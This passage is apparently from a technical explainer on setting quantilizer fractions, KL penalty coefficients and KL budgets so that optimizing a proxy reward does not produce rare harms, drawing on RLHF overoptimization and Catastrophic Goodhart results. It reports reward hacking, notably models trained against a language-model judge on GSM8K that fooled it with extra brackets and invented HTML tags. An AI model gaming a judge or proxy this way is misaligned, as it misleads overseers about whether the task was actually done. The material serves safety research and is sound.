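| Reference policy | 1 | 0.50 |
| Each step at q = 0.89 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Whole plan at q = 0.1 | 10 | 0.61 |
| Each step at q = 0.1 | 10²⁰ | 0.95 |

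The gain also shrinks as plans get longer. With 100 steps, quantilizing the whole plan at q = 0.1 earns only about 0.55 per step, because a plan that does well at nearly every step is extremely rare under the reference policy. A designer with a long task must accept a modest improvement, use a far smaller q, or assume something about how costs combine across steps.

Vanessa Kosoy's approach takes the last option. It covers problems where a system moves between states over time, and it assumes that the hidden cost is an unknown penalty for being in each state, added up over time. The system then maximizes

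E_π[R̂] − k · max over s of Z_π(s)/Z_π₀(s),

where Z_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later time counting for less, and k is the largest average penalty that the reference policy could be incurring. The ratio plays the part of 1/q, but it limits how much more often the system visits a state instead of how much likelier a whole sequence becomes. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proves that an algorithm can find the best such policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the work doesn't explode as the problem grows.

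The assumption about costs still has to be true. In the trading example, the harm depends on the whole record of trades, so each state would have to include that record. A million trades have 2^1,000,000 possible records, too many for any algorithm that has to list the states.

### Deriving q from the proxy's error

A designer who can bound k, the proxy's average overestimate under the reference policy, can choose q without stating a tolerance, by maximizing the guaranteed true reward, E_Q[R̂] − k/q.

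Suppose the reference policy's actions have proxy rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q of actions then has an average proxy reward of 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is 1 − q/2 − k/q. This is highest at q = √(2k). If k is 0.02, the best q is 0.2 and the guarantee is 0.80. If k is 0.005, the best q is 0.1 and the guarantee is 0.90. When k is 0.5 or more, the best q is 1, which means imitating the reference policy.

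To bound k, the designer can judge the true reward of a fresh sample of the reference policy's actions and add a margin for sampling error to the average error found. If each action's error lies between 0 and 1, a standard margin for 10,000 actions is about 0.012 at 95% confidence, so the rule gives q ≈ 0.16 even if the sample shows no error. If a single error could be as large as 1,000, the margin is about 12 and the rule gives imitation of the reference policy.

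A more elaborate version replaces the single proxy with a model that gives a probability distribution over each plan's true reward. The designer tests how well the model predicts true rewards on the reference policy's plans, then finds the policy with the best worst case over all true rewards that fit the test result. This calculation determines the degree of caution, so a more reliable model allows a smaller q. The resulting policy is often a quantilizer, but it can leave out the highest-ranked plans when their estimates are too uncertain. The calculation uses a fixed scale for true reward, such as 0 to 1, so the designer still has to decide how much worse a catastrophe is than a failed task.

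Everitt and colleagues derive a similar square-root rule for a quantilizer that sets a threshold on reward instead of a fraction of actions. Their agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks at random from the states whose observed reward is at least δ and stays there. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and at most a fraction f of states are corrupt, meaning their observed reward is false.

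They also assume that high rewards are common: for any δ, at most a share δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least a share 1 − δ of states therefore pass the threshold. In the worst case, every corrupt state passes and is worth nothing, so the average true reward is at least

δ · (1 − f/(1 − δ)).

The agent's guaranteed average reward is highest when the threshold is δ = 1 − √f, where f is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the best threshold is about 0.97 and the agent receives an average reward of at least 0.94.

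Everitt and colleagues tested the quantilizer on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the other tiles 0.1. The formula gives δ = 0.8. With four goal tiles, the quantilizer averaged a true reward of 0.77 at that threshold, while an ordinary reinforcement learner averaged 0.01. With one goal tile, the quantilizer averaged only 0.05 at δ = 0.8, but 0.38 at δ = 0.2.

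The formula guarantees at least 0.64 for this grid only if high rewards are common, but almost every tile was worth 0.1. The scarcity of high rewards doesn't explain why the lower threshold did better, because both thresholds admit the same tiles. The difference probably came from how the agent learned or explored.

The paper leaves open whether a "parameter free" agent could adjust δ as it gains experience. Such an agent would need some outside check on its rewards, because it can't tell from observed reward alone which states are corrupt.

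### Experiments with human demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an agent could exploit:

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | distance to the right | reaching the goal quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | forward lean | staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | game score | score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between bumpers |

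He ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and, for each q, trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q. He tested q = 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, averaged the results over five training runs, and compared them with imitating all the demonstrations and with reinforcement learning on the proxy.

On all three tasks, the reinforcement learners earned high proxy reward but low true reward, and the quantilizers beat them. On Hopper, quantilizing with q = 0.01 was also substantially better than plain imitation, but larger values of q made little difference. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden penalty could only lower the score.

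The theory describes an exact quantilizer, so these results don't contradict it. Carey notes that his systems had only samples from the reference policy and could only approximate the top fraction. The samples were also small. At q = 0.01, the network had about 38 demonstrations to learn from on Hopper, 9 on Mountain Car and 4 on Video Pinball. A designer who trains a quantilizer on demonstrations therefore faces a second lower limit on q, set by the amount of data. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

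### How much depends on q

Some critics argue that designers would do better to improve the reference policy and the proxy than to tune q. Changing q only trades proxy reward against risk, while improving the other two makes a better tradeoff possible. For example, if designers filter out half of the harmful drafts, C halves, and they can halve q while staying within the same tolerance.

The reference policy also determines how likely each kind of harm is. Everitt and colleagues describe a case where an agent can reach a single corrupt, high-reward state in many ways. If the agent samples from high-reward policies, most of them lead to that state, so randomizing gives little protection. They propose sampling from policies that earn their rewards in different states, but the method is too demanding to run in practice.

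In the evenly spread example with k = 0.02, the best q is 0.2, which guarantees a true reward of 0.80. Halving or doubling q lowers the guarantee only to 0.75, but reducing q to 0.02, a tenth of its best value, lowers it to −0.01, well below the 0.48 that imitation guarantees. Cutting k to 0.005 raises the best guarantee to 0.90.

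## Choosing the KL coefficient or KL budget

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. KL regularization penalizes the average log of the ratio between the new and reference probabilities without capping the ratio for individual actions, so a rare action can become common if its proxy reward is high enough. In the running example, halving the KL coefficient β turns a mostly harmless assistant into one that almost always does harm.

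### The best policy for a given β

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in a few steps. First, write the objective as a single sum:

E_π[R̂] − β · KL(π‖π₀) = −β · Σ π(a) · [ ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − R̂(a)/β ].

Then define a new policy that reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the proxy reward:

π\*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(R̂(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) · exp(R̂(a)/β).

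Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π\* into the sum turns the objective into

β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best policy.

In the running example, the harmful plan scores 1 more than an ordinary plan, so optimization multiplies the odds of harm, initially one in a million, by exp(1/β). Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises this multiplier from about 22,000 to about 485 million, and raises the probability that the assistant carries out the harmful plan from about 2% to 99.8%.

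The table adds a second version of the example, in which one draft in 50 is an unusually good plan with a proxy reward of 1.5.

| β | Harmful plan, original example | Good plan, second version | Harmful plan, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003% | 3% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 20% | 0.012% |
| 0.1 | 2.2% | 75% | 0.55% |
| 0.07 | 62% | 91% | 5.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 48% | 52% |

If a designer lowers β and tracks how often the assistant finds the good plan, that rate rises steadily until β reaches about 0.07. At β = 0.2, a test of 1,000 plans has only an 11% chance of including a harmful one.

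The solution also gives a way to derive β from a tolerance. Let R_max be the highest proxy reward that any plan can earn and R̄ the average under the reference policy. Because Z is at least exp(R̄/β), the probability of harm is at most p0 · exp((R_max − R̄)/β). To keep it below a tolerance T that is larger than p0, it is enough that

β ≥ (R_max − R̄) / ln(T/p0).

For a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ per decision, β must be at least 1/ln 10 ≈ 0.43. The designer can measure R̄ by scoring drafts and can fix R_max by capping the proxy. The base rate p0 is harder to estimate, as it was for quantilizers. If p0 is really five in a million, the same tolerance requires β ≥ 1.4.

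Like the impact weight λ, β has to scale with the proxy reward. Adding a constant to the proxy has no effect because the constant cancels in Z.

### Penalty or budget

For a fixed proxy and reference policy, a KL penalty and a hard KL budget produce the same family of policies. Each β produces a policy at some KL divergence K, and setting the budget to K produces the same policy. The penalty and the budget respond differently when the proxy changes.

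If the harmful plan scores 20 instead of 2, the chance of harm at β = 1 jumps from about three in a million to 99.4%, because the larger reward outweighs the penalty for the larger divergence. A budget of 0.08 nats limits the chance of harm to about 1% in both cases. However, the system reaches that limit even when the plan scores only 2, because it uses the whole budget whenever doing so raises the proxy at all.

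A budget is also easier to adjust in small steps. In the original example, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the divergence from 0.19 to 13.8 nats, while developers can set a budget anywhere in between. Some developers get a similar effect with a controller that adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a target.

A KL budget K must be tiny to guarantee safety regardless of what the proxy rewards. To keep the probability of harm below 10⁻⁵ even if the system uses the entire budget to make the harmful plan more likely, K must be at most about 0.000014 nats.

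### Measuring KL over tokens and responses

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so developers can measure KL at each token or over the whole response. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two approaches are equivalent when later tokens count as much as earlier ones. The KL of the whole response equals the sum of the KLs at each token, averaged over responses from the new policy.

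A small average KL per token can add up to a large KL over a whole response. At 0.1 nats per token, a 500-token response totals 50 nats, far more than the 13.8 nats needed to make a response certain when the reference policy gives it a one-in-a-million chance. A fixed limit on the per-token average also lets the total grow with response length.

Developers estimate KL from samples. They generate responses with the model in training, compute the log-probability of each response under that model and under the reference model, and average the differences. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) notes that developers often clip this difference for each sample because rare extreme values make training unstable. The paper shows that clipping reduces noise but leaves an error that more data does not remove.

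That error can matter most for rare harms. The difference for a policy that always carries out the harmful plan is 13.8. If the designer clips it at 5, the penalty covers little more than a third of the true divergence. With β = 0.15, the best policy does harm 0.08% of the time under the exact penalty and more than 90% of the time under the clipped one.

### How far optimization improves true reward

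The standard experiments on this question come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Gao and colleagues studied *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on comparisons between responses and then optimize a language model against it. Because human labels are expensive, they replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them.

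They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy model and the optimization method. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero gain at four times the peak's KL. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero gain at about 7.4 times the peak's KL.

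Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). A designer who knew the curve's coefficients, a and b, could calculate the best budget directly, but fitting them requires measurements of the gold reward.

Three other findings affect the choice of budget:

- **Method.** Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same point, so a budget found with one method doesn't carry over to the other.
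- **Policy size.** A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both.
- **Penalty.** Varying the KL coefficient changed where training settled but not the gold reward at a given KL. The penalty worked like stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on other training settings.

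They tested only two policy sizes, and neither model was capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately. They thought the curves might break down for models that could.

The same kind of curve appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's responses to human-written ones. The reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

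Aouad and colleagues addressed a question that the 2022 experiments had left open, which is how the budget should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the designer has M comparisons. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), the data cannot support any further gain. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

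They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, ln M explained 99.0%, the square root of M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. Because the first two fit almost equally well, the experiments are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

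This rule maximizes average reward and assumes that true reward has no catastrophic values. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, ln(pM) is about 12.6 nats. In the running example, that budget would let the assistant carry out the harmful plan about 93% of the time.

Tang and colleagues give a bound that does allow for rare failures. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap between a policy's average proxy reward and its average true reward is at most

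√(1 + χ²) · √L,

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the data that trained the reward model, and L is the reward model's mean squared error on that data. If that data comes from the reference policy, a policy that does harm 1% of the time is only 0.08 nats away, but the first factor is already about 10. For a policy that always does harm, it is 1,000. The second factor is the obstacle to using the bound, because developers usually cannot observe L from pairwise preferences.

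### Coefficients in use

Developers mostly choose β by trying several values. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the values they tried for the open Pythia and Qwen 2.5 models:

| Task | Model size | Fixed reference policy | Reference policy reset during training |
|---|---|---|---|
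| Summarizing Reddit posts | 1B | 0.03–0.08 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 2.8B | 0.04–0.10 | 0.25–0.4 |
| Following instructions | 0.5B | 0.03–0.15 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Following instructions | 1.5B | 0.03–0.15 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Following instructions | 3B | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.2–0.4 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.5B and 1.5B | 0.05, not tuned | – |

For the 1.5B instruction-following model, the best β with a fixed reference policy was 0.1. This value is a useful starting point only for a similar setup, because the effect of β depends on the reward scale and the implementation. For example, Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty in the training loss, while others subtract it from the reward. The reference policy is usually a model trained to imitate human demonstrations, so β limits distance from that model rather than from the people it imitates.

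Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026. The penalty has become less common in training for reasoning. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 removed it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it to make training more stable.

One reason to remove the KL penalty in reasoning training is that it slows training and may not improve the result. Reasoning training also often aims to move the model far from where it began, and the reward tends to be more reliable because a program checks the final answer against a known solution. Another reason, given in the paper that proposed resetting the reference policy for reasoning training, is that the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward.

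Experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, show how much depends on the reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained models with either a program or a small language model as the judge of correctness, then measured true accuracy:

| Judge | Model size | Before training | No penalty | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
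| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the program as judge, removing the KL penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. Removing it severely hurt the larger model when the language model was the judge. Models trained without the penalty learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer.

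Training without a KL penalty can also hurt performance when a program computes the reward. On a harder set of problems, a model trained this way kept improving on the easiest questions after step 250, but its accuracy on the hardest ones fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by step 1,000.

### Resetting the reference policy

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. The exponential solution shows what this does. If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the policy is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R̂(a)/β). The second round starts from that policy and multiplies it by the same exponential again. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to

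π₀(a) · exp(k · R̂(a)/β),

which is the optimum for a single round with coefficient β/k.

Resets therefore gradually weaken the KL penalty. At β = 0.4, one round of training in the running example raises the chance of harm to only 12 in a million. After four rounds, the effective coefficient is 0.1 and the chance of harm is 2.2%. After eight rounds, the chance of harm is 99.8%. A KL budget for each round has a similar weakness, because it doesn't limit the total distance from the original policy.

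If this were the whole story, a designer could skip the resets and use a smaller β. Ackermann and colleagues tested that on the summarization task, with a larger reward model supplying the gold reward. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary:

| Model | Fixed reference policy | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
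| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For Pythia 1B, no fixed β did as well as resetting the reference policy. Keeping the original reference policy and lowering β to β/k in round k worked better than a fixed β, but still worse than resetting.

Their explanation is that late in each round, the reward gradient shrinks and the model settles where small parameter changes barely affect the proxy reward. They found that the reward model was more accurate in these flat regions. Each reset starts the next round from such a region, which using a smaller β does not do.

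To test the explanation, they replaced the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient. On GSM8K, this beat the results in both columns of the earlier table in all four cases, reaching 67.8% for the larger model with the language-model judge. Resets were less consistent, doing slightly better than an ordinary KL penalty on the instruction-following task for the smallest model and worse for the other two. The theory behind the gradient penalty also doesn't rule out a region that is flat but wrong.

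Gao and colleagues considered the case where developers retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons in each of k rounds. If the constants in their curves stayed the same across rounds, this would add b · d · ln k to the final gold reward. Unlike a reset, retraining gives the system new information about what people want.

### When proxy errors have heavy tails

In some cases, no value of β or K makes the proxy a useful guide. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for proxies whose reward is *heavy-tailed* under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. For such a proxy, some policy achieves arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

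The proof constructs such policies by choosing a high threshold x and raising the probability of proxy rewards above x to c/x. Each of these rewards is at least x, so together they add roughly c or more to the average. The KL divergence is about c/x times the log of the factor by which these rewards became more common. With a heavy tail, that log grows more slowly than x, so the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as x rises.

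For example, suppose a proxy reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³. To raise the average reward by at least 10 using rewards above 1,000, the policy must produce them 1% of the time, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Using rewards above a million requires only 0.0003 nats. If the probability were e⁻ˣ instead, a light tail, the required KL divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

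If true reward has a light tail, a policy very close to the reference policy in KL cannot have much higher true reward, so the proxy gain can be enormous while the true gain is close to zero. The exponential solution also fails in this case because Z is infinite for every β and the penalized objective has no maximum.

This part of the result requires the outcome to depend only on the text the model produces, which fits ordinary RLHF, but it doesn't require errors to be independent of true reward. It shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think a system trained with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and KL without limit, and that true reward might then rise as well. They consider the failure more likely under a KL cap, where the system can gain most by making its reward hacks more extreme.

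They also proved that if errors and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β towards zero raises average true reward without limit. This result can fail without independence. Suppose a proxy is right on average at every level of quality but makes errors only on middling responses. Responses with extreme proxy scores are then mostly middling ones with large errors, and selecting for them gives no more true reward than the reference policy.

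Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, for heavy-tailed scores. The larger model's scores on 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Its scores on 30,000 random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model overrated. Producing the best one 1% of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03.

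This is fairly good evidence that those two models were light-tailed, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. Light tails alone also don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues observed, since light-tailed errors that are independent of true reward would not produce it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors depend on true reward, so that the responses the proxy overrates most also tend to be bad.

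A designer can remove a heavy tail by capping the proxy reward. This works poorly when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, as with the profits of a trading system, because the system then ignores differences between gains or losses beyond the cap. A cap also doesn't make a small β safe. In the running example the proxy never exceeds 2, yet at β = 0.05 the assistant carries out the harmful plan almost every time.

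## Converting between quantile size, KL budget and penalty coefficient

Each setting of q, K or β produces a policy with some KL divergence from the reference policy, so a designer can put all three on one scale. The conversion is exact for a quantilizer, but for a KL coefficient it also depends on how the proxy scores the reference policy's actions. Two policies with the same KL divergence can still differ greatly in how much harm they do.

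### Quantile size

Every action in a quantilizer's pool is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the log of the ratio is the same for all of them, and so is the average:

KL(Q‖π₀) = Σ Q(a) · ln(1/q) = ln(1/q).

*Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself instead of its log, and subtracts 1 so that identical policies score zero:

χ²(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · π(a)/π₀(a) − 1.

A quantilizer takes each action in its pool with 1/q times the probability the reference policy gives it, so its chi-squared divergence from that policy is 1/q − 1. At q = 0.1, the KL divergence is 2.3 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 9. At q = 0.01, they are 4.6 nats and 99. Both divergences are smaller if the last action only partly fits in the pool.

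KL and chi-squared divergence are related through the *Rényi divergences*, a family whose members are indexed by order. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) surveys this family. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), and order infinity is the log of the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities. As the order rises, the divergence grows for most policies and never falls. For a quantilizer, it is ln(1/q) at every order.

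### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference policy. Let u be a response's percentile, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the form that *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses. The reference policy's own density is 1 everywhere, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio between the two policies. The average of ln u under the new density is −1/n, which gives

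KL = ln n + (n − 1) · E[ln u] = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10 this is 1.40 nats, and for large n it is about one nat less than ln n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. They also proved that if no two outputs share a score and none has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore accurate for long responses, where any particular text is extremely unlikely, and poor for short answers. Mroueh (2024) showed in *Information Theoretic Guarantees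 For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when every response has its own score and the scores vary continuously.

The formula also fails when plans have tied scores. In the original running example, all ordinary plans score 1, so best-of-10,000 picks the harmful plan if it appears, which happens about 1% of the time, and otherwise returns a random ordinary plan. The formula gives a divergence of 8.2 nats, but the true value is 0.08 nats.

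The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make a rare action at most n times as likely, the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. At n = 10, the quantilizer's average percentile is 95% and best-of-10's is 91%, consistent with Taylor's proof that quantilizers get the most proxy reward under such a cap. But best-of-10 does better at equal KL, because a quantilizer with the same 1.40 nats has q ≈ 0.25 and an average percentile of 88%.

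Best-of-n also corresponds to a KL coefficient, though for a different reward. *BOND* (2024), which trains a model to reproduce the best-of-n distribution, shows that this distribution is the optimum of a KL-penalized problem whose reward is the log of the percentile u. Since n·uⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to exp((n − 1)·ln u), the matching coefficient is β = 1/(n − 1). This reward depends only on rank, so it is the same whether the harmful plan scores 2 or 20. But a model that only approximates the best-of-n distribution may exceed the cap of n on the probability ratio, and checking only average divergence during training can miss this.

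### From a KL budget to a coefficient

The link between a budget K and a coefficient β comes from *Lagrangian duality*, a method that replaces a hard limit with a price. For any β above zero, define

g(β) = max over π of { E_π[R̂] − β · KL(π‖π₀) } + β · K.

A policy within the budget has KL ≤ K, so g(β) is at least as large as its proxy reward. Every β therefore gives an upper limit on what the budget can achieve. The maximum in braces equals β·ln Z, where Z is the normalizing sum from the exponential solution; *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this from a general identity. The slope of g is then

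K − KL(π\*‖π₀),

where π\* is the best policy for that β. The slope is zero when π\* uses exactly K nats. At that point g(β) equals the proxy reward of π\*, so no policy within the budget can do better.

The β that matches a KL budget is the rate at which the best attainable proxy reward rises as the budget is loosened. If β is 0.2, loosening the budget by 0.01 nats raises that reward by about 0.002. If the budget is already large enough to choose the top-scoring action every time, loosening it further adds no reward, so β is zero.

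To find the price, a designer needs to know how proxy rewards are distributed under the reference policy. The same budget of 10 nats corresponds to very different coefficients:

| Proxy reward under the reference policy | Link between K and β | β at 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ = 1 | K = σ²/(2β²) | 0.22 |
| Running example: one plan in a million scores 1 higher | solved numerically | 0.067 |
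| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | K ≈ ln(1/β) − 1 | 0.000017 |

Rescaling the reward also changes the β needed for a given KL budget. *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) used coefficients of 5, 50 and 500, far above the usual values for language models, because its reward, a negative squared error, was large in magnitude.

The best coefficient also varies with the reward model and the task. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), lowering β caused large drops in overall performance with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but performance held up much better with a 70-billion-parameter one. On one evaluation, scores kept improving down to the lowest β tested. GPT-4 judged that evaluation, and the reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so the result is weak evidence that a low β is safe elsewhere.

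Even within one training run, the same β can produce different divergences on different prompts. Suppose proxy rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 3 on another. At β = 1, the best policy is 0.5 nats from the reference policy on the first prompt and 4.5 on the second, which match quantilizers with q = 0.61 and q = 0.011. A fixed q gives every prompt the same divergence, but a KL budget may not, because developers usually average it over prompts, as Mroueh does in stating the problem. An average of 10 nats allows 100 nats on one prompt in ten if the policy matches the reference on the others.

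In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a chat, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. With a fixed KL penalty coefficient per token, the penalty no longer constrained the agent once it found a high-reward strategy. When the coefficient was high enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful, so they switched to a hard KL budget for the whole conversation.

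### Equal divergence, unequal harm

A quantilizer with q = e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.000045, has a KL divergence of exactly 10 nats from its reference policy and a chi-squared divergence of 22,025. We can bound the harm possible at each divergence by grouping all actions into harmful and harmless. Grouping can never increase a divergence, so a limit on the full policy also limits the two-outcome version. P is the new probability of harm, and p0 is 10⁻⁶ as before.

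**Limit on the largest ratio.** No action becomes more than e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 times as likely, so

P ≤ p0/q = 10⁻⁶ × 22,026 ≈ 2.2%.

**Limit on chi-squared divergence.** With two outcomes, the divergence is (P − p0)²/(p0(1 − p0)). Setting this to 22,025 and solving gives

P = p0 + √(22,025 · p0 · (1 − p0)) ≈ 14.8%.

**Limit on KL divergence.** With two outcomes, the limit is

P · ln(P/p0) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − p0)) ≤ 10.

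There is no simple formula for P, but trial and error gives 76.3%. At that value, the harmful plan is about 763,000 times as likely as before, a log-ratio of 13.55, and everything else has a log-ratio of ln 0.237 ≈ −1.44. The weighted average is 0.763 × 13.55 − 0.237 × 1.44 ≈ 10.

All three limits are attainable. A policy can raise the probability of harm to the stated value and otherwise behave like the reference policy, with every harmless action scaled down by the same factor. The gap between the limits is even wider at milder settings:

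| q | KL (nats) | χ² | Most harm under the ratio cap | Most harm under the same χ² | Most harm under the same KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 99 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 38% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 55% |
| e⁻¹⁰ | 10 | 22,025 | 2.2% | 15% | 76% |

The rest of the Rényi family fills in the range between these limits. According to a bound in *Renyi Differential Privacy* (2017), a policy with Rényi divergence D of order α satisfies

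P ≤ (e^D · p0)^((α−1)/α).

With D = 10, the bound is 28% at order 1.5, 15% at order 2 and 3.2% at order 10, and it approaches 2.2% as the order rises. As the order falls toward 1, the exponent approaches zero and the bound approaches 100%, so KL (order 1) needs the separate calculation above.

The measures diverge because they treat large ratios differently. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the KL penalty on an action grows in proportion to its log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it. A KL-limited policy can also earn more proxy reward than a quantilizer with the same KL, because it can make a few ratios very large. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the best policy at 2.3 nats gains 2.15, while the quantilizer gains 1.75.

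*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that for long outputs of independent tokens, best-of-n comes close to the best policy under a KL budget if n is the exponential of that budget. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) studies the same connection when tokens depend on earlier ones. In these settings the log-ratio for a whole output is a sum of many small contributions, so it usually stays near its average. This averaging doesn't happen when the high reward comes from a single rare plan, so the two policies can still differ widely. In the running example, best-of-22,026 does harm 2.2% of the time and the best policy at 10 nats does harm 76% of the time. Mroueh gives a version of the result for finite n, but here it only guarantees that the two policies are within about 400,000 nats of each other, when the true figure is 1.3.

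### What a designer should limit

*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) draws the same distinction. It compares a model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model, the probability of copying the work is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under the safe model. The paper proves a similar bound for KL only if the log-ratio is concentrated, meaning nearly always close to its average. A quantilizer meets this condition perfectly because its log-ratio never varies, whereas the 76% policy is far from meeting it because its log-ratio is either 13.55 or −1.44.

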